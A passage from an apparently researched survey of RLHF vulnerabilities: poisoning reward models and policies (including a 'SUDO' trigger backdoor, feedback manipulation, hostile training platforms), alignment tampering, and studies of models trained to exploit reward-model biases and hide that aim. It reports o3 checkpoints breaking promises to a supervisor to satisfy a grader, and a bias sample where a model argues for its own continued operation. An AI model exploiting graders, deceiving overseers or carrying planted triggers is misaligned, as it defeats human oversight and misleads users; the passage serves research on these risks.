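| HH-RLHF | Negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP | Positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP | Negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on clean pairs stayed within 0.2 points of its original value. On SHP, even the clean reward model usually preferred the poisoned answers, perhaps because a language model had written them while Reddit users had written the originals. The attack therefore added only 21 to 29 points on SHP, compared with about 65 on HH-RLHF.

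Most of the added pairs compared a poisoned answer with one that people had rejected, and no training pair compared a poisoned answer with the originally preferred one. The preference for poisoned answers still extended to that comparison because a reward model gives each answer a single score. If the model learns to add a bonus for the mention in the poisoned answers, the bonus applies whatever the other answer is.

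The team trained an 11-billion-parameter policy against these reward models in three rounds. In each round, the policy generated 32 answers per prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the policy learned to imitate the selected answers. This can quickly make a rare behavior common. If 1% of answers contain the mention and the reward model always scores them highest, about 28% of the selected answers contain it. A policy that learned to match this rate would produce at least one such answer for nearly every prompt in the next round, so nearly every selected answer would contain the mention.

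Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone succeeded. Positive mentions reached at least 95% of test prompts for all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%. The most successful attacks would be easy to notice, because the model mentioned the target even in answers to unrelated questions.

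The poisoned answers were also used for supervised fine-tuning, so some policies already produced the mentions before the reward model had any influence. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned policy included the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that a clean policy already mentions about that often.

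### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Rando and Tramèr studied a backdoor that removes a model's safety training. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them and marks the more harmful answer as better. The researchers simulated this by altering the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, with "SUDO" as the secret word. They then measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 2 gave the safer of two answers the higher score.

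| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

If the trigger reversed all the model's rankings, its accuracy would fall from 74% to 26%. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, caused about two-thirds of that drop. Poisoning 5% caused almost all of it, which explains why poisoning 10% made little further difference. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was equally vulnerable, and six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

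So few pairs are enough partly because a made-up trigger appears in no honest pairs, so no honest labels contradict the poisoned ones. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark that tested many models. The effect of poisoned preference data was log-linear, and small amounts had a disproportionately large influence.

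Wang and colleagues objected that a word like "SUDO" would be easy to find in the data, so they adapted RankPoison to use an ordinary word as the trigger and flipped labels only for questions containing "How". The resulting policy wrote a longer answer than the clean policy for 70% of prompts with the trigger. The attack also changed answers to prompts without the trigger. Of those answers, 54% were longer than the clean policy's, and the share that were harmful rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

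### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned policy

Rando and Tramèr next used PPO to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against their poisoned reward models. They gave each policy 224 harmful requests with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in the policies only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share that was enough to mislead the reward model. This threshold was about the same for both policy sizes.

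Rando and Tramèr suggest several reasons for the difference. During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers, so the policy has to produce harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger before the reward model can reinforce them. A higher poisoning rate makes this more likely because it puts the trigger in more of the training prompts. It also makes the reward model more confident in its reversed preference. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poisoned data because it has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree.

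At a poisoning rate of 4%, the trigger had already reversed most of the reward model's rankings, yet the policy remained safe. Another likely reason the policy resists the attack is that it uses the same weights for all prompts. At a rate of 0.5%, only 1 prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and on the other 199 the policy earns reward for harmless answers. This training probably carries over to prompts with the trigger and counteracts the attack.

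Two other experiments fit this explanation. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor appeared if PPO went through the prompts twice, but it was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. The two passes included more prompts with the trigger in total (6% of the dataset's size, compared with 5%), so the share of prompts with the trigger apparently mattered more than their number. The attack also worked at 3% if every poisoned prompt concerned murder, which made the poisoned share much higher within that subject. The backdoor then had limited effect on other harmful subjects.

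Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but more general. When the researchers trained models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the trigger did not produce harmful answers to new prompts.

These results assume that the developers check nothing and reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, both of which favour the attacker. If they used other prompts, the trigger might never appear during that stage. The policies were also poor assistants. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, policies trained with 10% poisoned data answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. The clean reward model scored only harmlessness, so its scores could not reveal this loss of quality.

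#### Direct preference optimisation

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found DPO much easier to poison than PPO-based methods. In tests on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They put the minimum for PPO-based methods at 4%.

A plausible reason is that DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's pairs. The loss raises the probability of the harmful answer relative to the safe one, even if the policy would never have written the harmful answer itself. The 0.5% figure also matches the share of poisoned data that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward models. This may be because DPO's loss is similar to the one used to train reward models, but the match could be partly a coincidence, since the studies used different models.

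The choice of which pairs to poison may also matter more under DPO than with a reward model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on planted behaviours, reports that attacks that selected pairs using scores derived from DPO were highly effective. Rando and Tramèr found that, for their reward models, poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

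PPO offers less protection against attacks that alter behaviour the policy already shows. The policy produces answers of different lengths from the first step, so the reward model can compare them immediately. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) repeated RankPoison with DPO. On a smaller version of the dataset used in the original attack, the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model became 29% longer, similar to the 36% measured in the original attack with PPO. On HH-RLHF, the same model's answers more than doubled in length. For this behaviour, the dataset seems to matter more than whether developers use PPO or DPO.

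### User feedback and training platforms

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr warned that preference data would become harder to check if developers automatically learned from the feedback of millions of untrusted users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could exploit such a system just by sending prompts and clicking upvote or downvote. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces the answer the attacker wants only some of the time. The attacker upvotes that answer when it appears and downvotes the others, and preference training then makes it more likely for all users.

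In experiments, Hillel and colleagues used this feedback to plant false facts and plausible but invented financial news. They also made a model more likely to write insecure code. These results suggest that preference training, often seen as a way to adjust a model's tone or manners, can also change what the model states as fact.

The attack works only if the model produces the unwanted content at least occasionally. Its effect on a commercial assistant would also depend on how many other ratings the developer collects and how it weights and filters them.

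At the other extreme, an attacker might control the software that trains the model. TRL, a free library for this kind of training, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, and many of its users don't need to understand the algorithms inside it. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a platform that secretly works against its users. A classifier in the platform identifies preference pairs on a subject the attacker has chosen, and the platform flips their labels before training the reward model. If the dataset has no such pairs, the platform behaves normally. A user who inspects the original dataset would not see the flipped labels, because the platform changes them only during training.

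In one test, the user wanted to reduce hate speech and supplied 6,192 pairs, a quarter of which contained hate speech. The platform flipped between 25% and 100% of the labels on the pairs with hate speech. When it flipped a quarter of them, or about 6% of the whole dataset, the accuracy of one small reward model fell from 65.7% to 63.7%. When it flipped all of them, accuracy fell to 59.1%. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to answers from policies trained on flipped labels, although the pattern varied between policies.

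This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the largest policy had fewer than 1 billion parameters and no people judged the answers. It also understates what an attacker who controls the platform could do, since they could change the reward directly during training instead of manipulating the labels.

### How many labels an attacker has to flip

Experiments show that particular attacks work, but they can't rule out a cheaper one. Kusaka and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum number of flips for a simplified reward model. This model describes each answer by n fixed features and scores it with a weighted sum of them, and training adjusts only the weights w. For pair i, let d_i be the difference between the two answers' features and q_i the probability that annotators prefer the first answer. The average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

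Σ σ(w · d_i) · d_i = Σ q_i · d_i.

The labels affect only the right-hand side, which is a list of n numbers, so any two sets of labels that give the same list produce the same reward model. If there are many more pairs than features, many sets of flips have the same effect, and the attacker can choose the smallest. For example, if the answers in one pair differ twice as much in every feature as the answers in another, flipping the first pair's label has the same effect as flipping the labels of two pairs like the second.

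Kusaka and colleagues used this result to reduce the number of flips in RankPoison, which originally changed 5% of the labels. They tested their method with DPO on three language models with up to 13 billion parameters. On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, it needed 8% to 13% fewer flips and lengthened the models' answers at least about as much as the original attack. On HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 pairs, it needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, but the attack became weaker; for the smallest model, the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

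The calculation also implies that a reward model with more features is harder to manipulate, because fewer sets of labels are interchangeable. Its assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the features and can adjust the probability of each label freely, whereas a real attacker can only flip a label or leave it unchanged.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum for DPO, again for a simplified policy based on fixed features. In their model, flipping one label changes the gradient of the total loss by a fixed vector with a length of at most 2β, where β is DPO's penalty weight. Suppose that G is the length of the clean loss's gradient at the policy the attacker wants. For training to end at that policy, the flips together must cancel this gradient, so

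number of flips ≥ G / (2β).

With β = 0.1 and G = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The gradient is a sum over all pairs, so if the dataset were ten times as large with the same mix, G and the minimum number of flips would also be roughly ten times as large. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of attacks that add pairs, in which the number required grows in proportion to the dataset. Both results are consistent with the earlier counting example, in which the attacker always needed 1% of the data.

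The formula gives a minimum attack size, but an attack of that size may not exist. Determining whether any set of flips can produce a given policy is computationally intractable in general. Language models learn their own features during training, so neither analysis gives a guaranteed safe limit for a real system.

### Experiments and real attacks

All these results come from mathematics or from experiments in which researchers ran the attack themselves. None documents an attack on a deployed assistant, and they can't show whether anyone has attempted one. Researchers usually argue that the threat is realistic because outsiders have access to the data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoning in image generators, surveyed 14 popular models and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had used RLHF. It concludes that poisoned rewards are a realistic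 route of attack, but widespread use of RLHF shows only that there are more possible targets.

Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical. Whether it is depends on how many people label the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had each labelled an equal share, two of them would have supplied 5%. But those two would have had to poison everything they labelled, and even a simple comparison between annotators might have exposed them. With thousands of annotators, an attacker would need to recruit or imitate many more people.

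The measured results also mostly reflect the methods of 2022 and 2023. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters, several studies used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and the basic attacks were tested without checks on the data. Many developers now use language models to label answers, so a dishonest annotator has fewer labels to change. Developers still use public datasets, prompts written by outsiders and user ratings, so attackers who add pairs or manipulate feedback have lost less access than dishonest annotators have.

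## When the model being trained influences or targets its grader

Each of those attacks requires a person with access to preference pairs, ratings or training software. A policy can also distort its own training without an attacker, through the answers it contributes to the preference data, even if it has no knowledge of how training works. A more capable policy may also learn what its grader prefers and act on that.

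### A policy whose better answers carry a bias

Hahm and colleagues call it alignment tampering when a policy skews the preference data through its own answers. If the policy's better answers also tend to carry some bias, annotators who judge only quality will mostly choose biased answers. Since their labels don't record why they chose an answer, the reward model may learn to reward the bias itself. The mechanism doesn't require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it.

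To demonstrate it, the researchers built a policy with this property. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. The first kind was accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in almost every sentence. The second kind avoided the word and told the user to do harmful things without mentioning the consequences. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on both, using the common phrase "can you" as a trigger for the first kind. The resulting policy mentioned "AI" in 42% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 12% of its other answers.

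The researchers then built preference pairs from the policy's answers to 5,120 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst of four answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. As a check, 20 crowdworkers picked the best and worst answers for 1,000 prompts, yielding usable labels for 993.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Labels from GPT-4.1 | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
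| Biased | Unbiased | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Unbiased | Biased | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Biased | Biased | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 55.6% | 58.4% |

When only one of the two answers was biased, GPT-4.1 chose it 99.7% of the time and people chose it 96%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. The labels were therefore correct judgements of quality, and checking them for errors would not have revealed a problem.

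The reward model trained on these labels came to favour the word "AI". In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it gave the version with the word the higher score 77% of the time, with an average advantage of 0.61. The KL penalty in the PPO runs was too weak to restrain even a slight preference, because at the weight used (β = 0.001), a gap of 0.61 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by e^610 in the optimal policy.

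Under both PPO and DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to about 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also preferred the trained policies' answers to the original policy's, so a developer who tracked only this win rate would have concluded that training was going well.

The researchers repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine other biases. Three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three spread propaganda, such as the claim that women are superior to men. In the remaining three, the model argued for its own continued operation, asked for more information and resources, or sought feedback to improve its reasoning. All nine became more common as n increased.

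### Two causes of the increase

The bias could have spread for two reasons. Training makes good answers more common, and this policy's good answers contained "AI". The reward model had also learned to reward the word directly. Hahm and colleagues ran further experiments that help separate these explanations.

| Policy | Method | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PPO or DPO | 19% | about 100% |
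| Original | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Trained without the trigger | Best-of-16 | 45% | 97% |
| Biased answers only slightly better | Best-of-16 | 11% | 33% |
| Biased answers no better | Best-of-16 | – | no increase |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B, biased preference data | PPO | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, biased preference data | PPO | 11% | 15% |

To test the effect of quality alone, the researchers used four public reward models that hadn't been trained on the biased labels. On pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the answer without "AI". One, from the Skywork series, scored versions with the word 4.5 points lower on average. But when it scored the policy's own answers, the biased ones averaged −6.3 and the others −37.4. The difference in quality far outweighed the penalty for the word, so best-of-n still selected biased answers. Replacing a biased reward model with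 an unbiased one therefore doesn't solve the problem if the policy produces few good answers without the bias.

The last two rows show tests of the other cause. These policies had no built-in link between quality and the word, but the researchers trained the policies' reward models on the biased preference pairs. The bias still grew, which shows that it can pass to a different policy through the preference data. But the effect was much smaller. The figures come from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with the highest win rate in each run.

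The two causes also differ in how far they can spread a bias. A reward model that rewards only quality can't make a bias more common than it is among the good answers, while one that rewards the bias itself can keep spreading it until every answer has it. In the original policy, the first cause was enough to bring the bias close to 100%, because the researchers had made almost every good answer biased.

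### How likely such a correlation is to arise by itself

The experiments show what happens when the biased answers are also the better ones, but the researchers created that link by making the unbiased answers harmful. When they made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias did not grow. Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training.

Their weaker version of the link is less realistic than it sounds, because the biased answers were only slightly better but very consistently so. In pairs where only one answer was biased, GPT-4.1 chose it 97% of the time, compared with 38% in the version with equal quality. Features that arise naturally fall between these figures. In the preference data described earlier, structured answers won 65.5% of such pairs and more agreeable answers won 59%. None of the experiments tested a correlation in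 this range.

A moderate correlation could easily come from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a policy on answers from a strong model and a weaker one, and the policy imitates each half the time. The strong model has some verbal habit in 30% of its answers, and the weaker model has it in 10%. Labellers don't care about the habit, but they prefer an answer in the strong model's style to one in the weaker model's style 70% of the time. They choose at random between two answers in the same style. In pairs where only one answer has the habit, that answer will win 56% of the time.

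The effect of this on the trained policy depends on the reward model. If the reward model scores answers by quality alone, the habit can rise from 20% of answers to at most 30%. If it scores them by the habit alone, answers with the habit score 0.25 higher, and the optimal policy has the habit in 41% of its answers at β = 0.25 and 97% at β = 0.05. A real reward model would probably fall in between.

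This makes natural alignment tampering plausible for habits of style, such as length and formatting, which often accompany quality. It is less plausible for brand promotion or self-preservation, because a model's better answers have no obvious reason to contain them. Fulay and colleagues (2024) found political bias in reward models trained to prefer truthful answers, and Hahm and colleagues cite this as a sign that good qualities can come with unintended ones. But the finding concerns reward models, and it doesn't show that a policy's better answers to a given prompt are more politically biased than its worse ones.

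Someone could also create the correlation deliberately by supplying fine-tuning data in which only the good answers carry a bias. Honest annotators would then favour the biased answers because they are better, so the attacker would not need to change any labels. The standard defences that the researchers tried reduced the bias but also lowered quality.

### A policy trained to exploit reward-model biases

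Alignment tampering works even if the policy has no information about its reward model. But language models train on large amounts of text about AI, including descriptions of real faults in reward models. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading public reward model often favours redundant spacing and made-up content.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model that exploits such faults. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes their method and repeats the work with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both teams started by training a model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate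 is completely inappropriate, and penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

The next stage taught the model to act on this information. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Haiku on answers that exploited the biases, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour and teach the model to conceal its aim. They left five of the biases out of this stage, so the model had trained on descriptions of these five but had never received a reward for exploiting them.

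Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO for this stage. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. A classifier counted how many of the listed biases each answer exploited, and the team paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They removed every example that the classifier flagged as one where any of the five held-out biases appeared or could have applied.

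After DPO, the model more often exploited both the biases it was trained to exploit and the held-out ones. The training rule from earlier sections can't by itself explain the increase for held-out biases, because it covers only features that appear in the policy's sampled answers. Training on some biases changed how the model used what it had learned from documents about others. A preference attributed to a reward model can thus influence a policy even if no reward model has ever scored an answer that reflects that preference.

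The result depended on the training method. When the team instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more often than before but the held-out ones less often. The team suspects that its filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but did not appear, and imitating these would teach the model to avoid that bias. DPO compares two answers, so it would not teach the model to avoid a held-out bias that neither answer contains.

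The model might have generalised because it learned to do whatever reward models prefer, or because it learned to show any odd behaviour described in those particular documents. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers placed news articles in the prompt, one of which attributed a new preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, so the evidence that the replication targets reward models in general is weak.

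Both teams set out to create this behaviour, so their models show that it is possible but not that ordinary training produces it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined one setting from a paper that had reported that ordinary training does produce it. Under more realistic conditions, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%.

### Why a changed belief is not enough

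OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had trained to show it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. For example, it might write good code because training reinforced it, without using any information about who or what scores the code.

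The researchers tested this by changing what the model believed about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed. Telling the model in the prompt doesn't work well, because it may not believe the statement or may recognise the test. They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, the same technique that gave the Marks model its information about reward models. They trained the model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and papers that presented a claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on that information, so the model had no example of the behaviour to copy.

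Even so, a change in behaviour has more than one explanation. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. Or it may have inferred that users like them too, which the researchers call belief transfer, and be writing them for the user's benefit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents may simply have made comprehensions more prominent in the model's output.

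Belief transfer occurred in their own early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not distinguish between the models.

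### Setting the grader against another authority

The solution was to give the grader and another authority opposite preferences. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops).

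A simple model shows why this works. Let g be +1 if the model believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes that the grader prefers loops, and let u be the same for users. Suppose that

log-odds of a comprehension = b + w_g · g + w_u · u,

where w_g and w_u are the weights that the model gives to the two preferences, and b covers everything else, including any extra prominence from the documents.

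If the documents describe only the grader's preference and the model assumes that users share it, u equals g, and switching the grader's preference changes the log-odds by 2(w_g + w_u). The change is 2 both for a model that gives weight only to the grader (w_g = 1, w_u = 0) and for one that gives weight only to users (w_g = 0, w_u = 1). If the documents describe the grader and users as having opposite preferences, u equals −g, and the change is 2(w_g − w_u), which is +2 for the first model and −2 for the second. In both cases b cancels out.

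The gap is relative, so a value of zero could mean that the model follows neither authority or that it gives both the same weight. It also doesn't measure whether the model follows authorities that the documents leave out, such as the written specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues compared four authorities: an automated OpenAI code grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. They used three choices of coding style in which neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on about 9,200 documents, half for each of the two authorities being compared.

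They first tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points for comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

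A stricter test used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to solve coding problems. Both had learned to edit the test files instead. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood had already noted that the gpt-oss model seemed to have absorbed its training more strongly, which is consistent with its larger increase.

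### Results from OpenAI's o3 training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released model. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

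Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other authority was the user, the leadership or EU law. In comparisons that did not involve the grader, the gap changed little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb synthetic documents better, because that should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including longer programming exercises.

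The researchers then tested honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a certain tool, but had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
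|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about as often before it saw any documents, probably because it already acted as if finishing the task was what counted. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

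In some transcripts, the late checkpoint stated its reasoning. In one, it wrote that graders usually check whether the tests pass, planned to make the promise and break it, and called this deception. The researchers chose these transcripts as striking examples. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%, so a developer who reads only the reasoning would miss some cases.

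This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader, at least on these tasks. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes this dependence is weaker, because it comes from a single run of one model family. Fine-tuning on documents may also have changed the checkpoints in unmeasured ways. Most of the tasks were short, and models did not always recall the documents' claims during complex tasks, so a small gap on complex tasks doesn't rule out reward-seeking. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, and policies may respond differently to a reward model trained on preference pairs.

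Newer models show signs of related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, grader awareness is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of its grader and still do what the user asked.

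### Why behaviour can change when only the belief changes

During training, the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developer. As in the earlier example of accuracy and lists, more training on tasks where the grader and developer agree can't distinguish between the two models.

The simple model above can illustrate this consequence, with honesty in place of comprehensions, the developer in place of users, and b set to zero. Suppose one model gives the grader's preference a weight of 2 and the developer's a weight of 0.5, and a second model has these weights the other way round. When the grader and developer both favour honesty, the log-odds are 2.5 for either model, and both are honest 92% of the time. Now suppose both models come to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task instead, while their weights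 and the developer's preference for honesty stay the same. The first model's log-odds fall to −1.5, and it is honest 18% of the time. The second model's fall only to 1.5, and it is honest 82% of the time.

A model's belief about its grader can change without fine-tuning, and the new belief can be false. In one test, a user asked the late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. A reward-seeking model might also change its behaviour if it concluded that no grader was present, but these experiments did not test that.

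Training against bad behaviour may not stop a model's behaviour from depending on what its grader rewards. If a developer penalises broken promises, a reward-seeking model could learn that the grader rewards honesty in this kind of situation. It would then behave better in those situations without becoming honest elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from their earlier work, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

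## Editing a reward model on purpose and predicting the result

Whether or not a policy has learned about its grader, a change in the grader's scores changes what training reinforces. Developers make such changes on purpose, usually to remove a preference they never intended. They can retrain the reward model, add a term to its output, give it new instructions or alter its internal activity. The edit always reaches the policy in the same form, as a change in the score of each answer:

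Δr(y) = r_new(y) − r_old(y).

If Δr is the same for every answer to a prompt, the edit has no effect on the policy, however large Δr is. If Δr varies between answers, the policy shifts towards those with the largest Δr.

### Retraining the model or adjusting its score

According to Wang and colleagues, developers most often edit a reward model by replacing it with a better one, such as one trained on more pairs. To weaken a particular preference, they can add pairs in which the preferred feature doesn't go along with quality. Retraining can change the score of any answer, including answers unrelated to the fault.

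Developers can also keep the pairs and change the loss. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a term that penalises the link between the score and a feature such as length. With a weight of 0.1 on this term, the reward model stayed biased. A weight of 1 substantially reduced the bias and gave the best accuracy on the RewardBench test set. A weight of 10 minimised the bias but made the model much worse at recognising good answers.

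A length penalty subtracts from the reward model's score without changing the network. One common version subtracts 0.001 points per character. An answer 1,000 characters longer than an equally good one then loses a full point, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it falls from 50% to 27%. A gentler correction estimates how the average score varies with length and subtracts that curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit the curve, because earlier methods often assumed a straight line, and reports improvements with both best-of-n and DPO. Where longer answers are better because they contain more, any correction based on length alone also removes some of the reward for quality.

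In ODIN, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model two output heads. One captures the effect of response length, so developers can discard it and train the language model on the other head's scores.

Ensembles combine several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score. Under the covariance rule, averaging partly cancels preferences that the models don't share. If headings have a covariance of 0.3 with one model's score and −0.1 with another's, they have a covariance of 0.1 with the average. Shared preferences remain, as they do when developers take the median of several graders. Taking the lowest score is stricter, since an answer that scores 3 with one model and 0.5 with the other gets 0.5, but it can't correct a shared error either. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one network, so each answer needs scoring only once. Eisenstein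 and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

With a rule-based term, developers choose Δr directly. For example, they might subtract 0.02 points for every heading after the fifth, which leaves the scores of all other answers unchanged. Adding a line to a rubric has a similar purpose, but its effect depends on how the judge interprets it. Both methods cover only faults that someone has thought of, and a policy may find a way around them. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a policy penalised for a detected hack can learn to hide the hack.

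### Instructions to a steerable reward model

If the reward model is a language model, developers can describe the preferences they want in its prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team built 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of preferred style, such as long or short and warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote answers with opposing stances to 24 questions, then rewrote them in the different styles. This gave 165,888 comparisons in which a model had to pick the answer a particular user would prefer. They tested four language models acting as judges and two trained reward models from the Skywork series.

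With no information about the user, the best model chose correctly 42% of the time. With the user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements of values and four of style, it reached about 75%. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the prompt included only the statements relevant to the question. That last figure is partly due to selection, because the team had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the relevant statements. The full profile also contained those statements, so the drop to 75% still shows that the models often failed to apply them.

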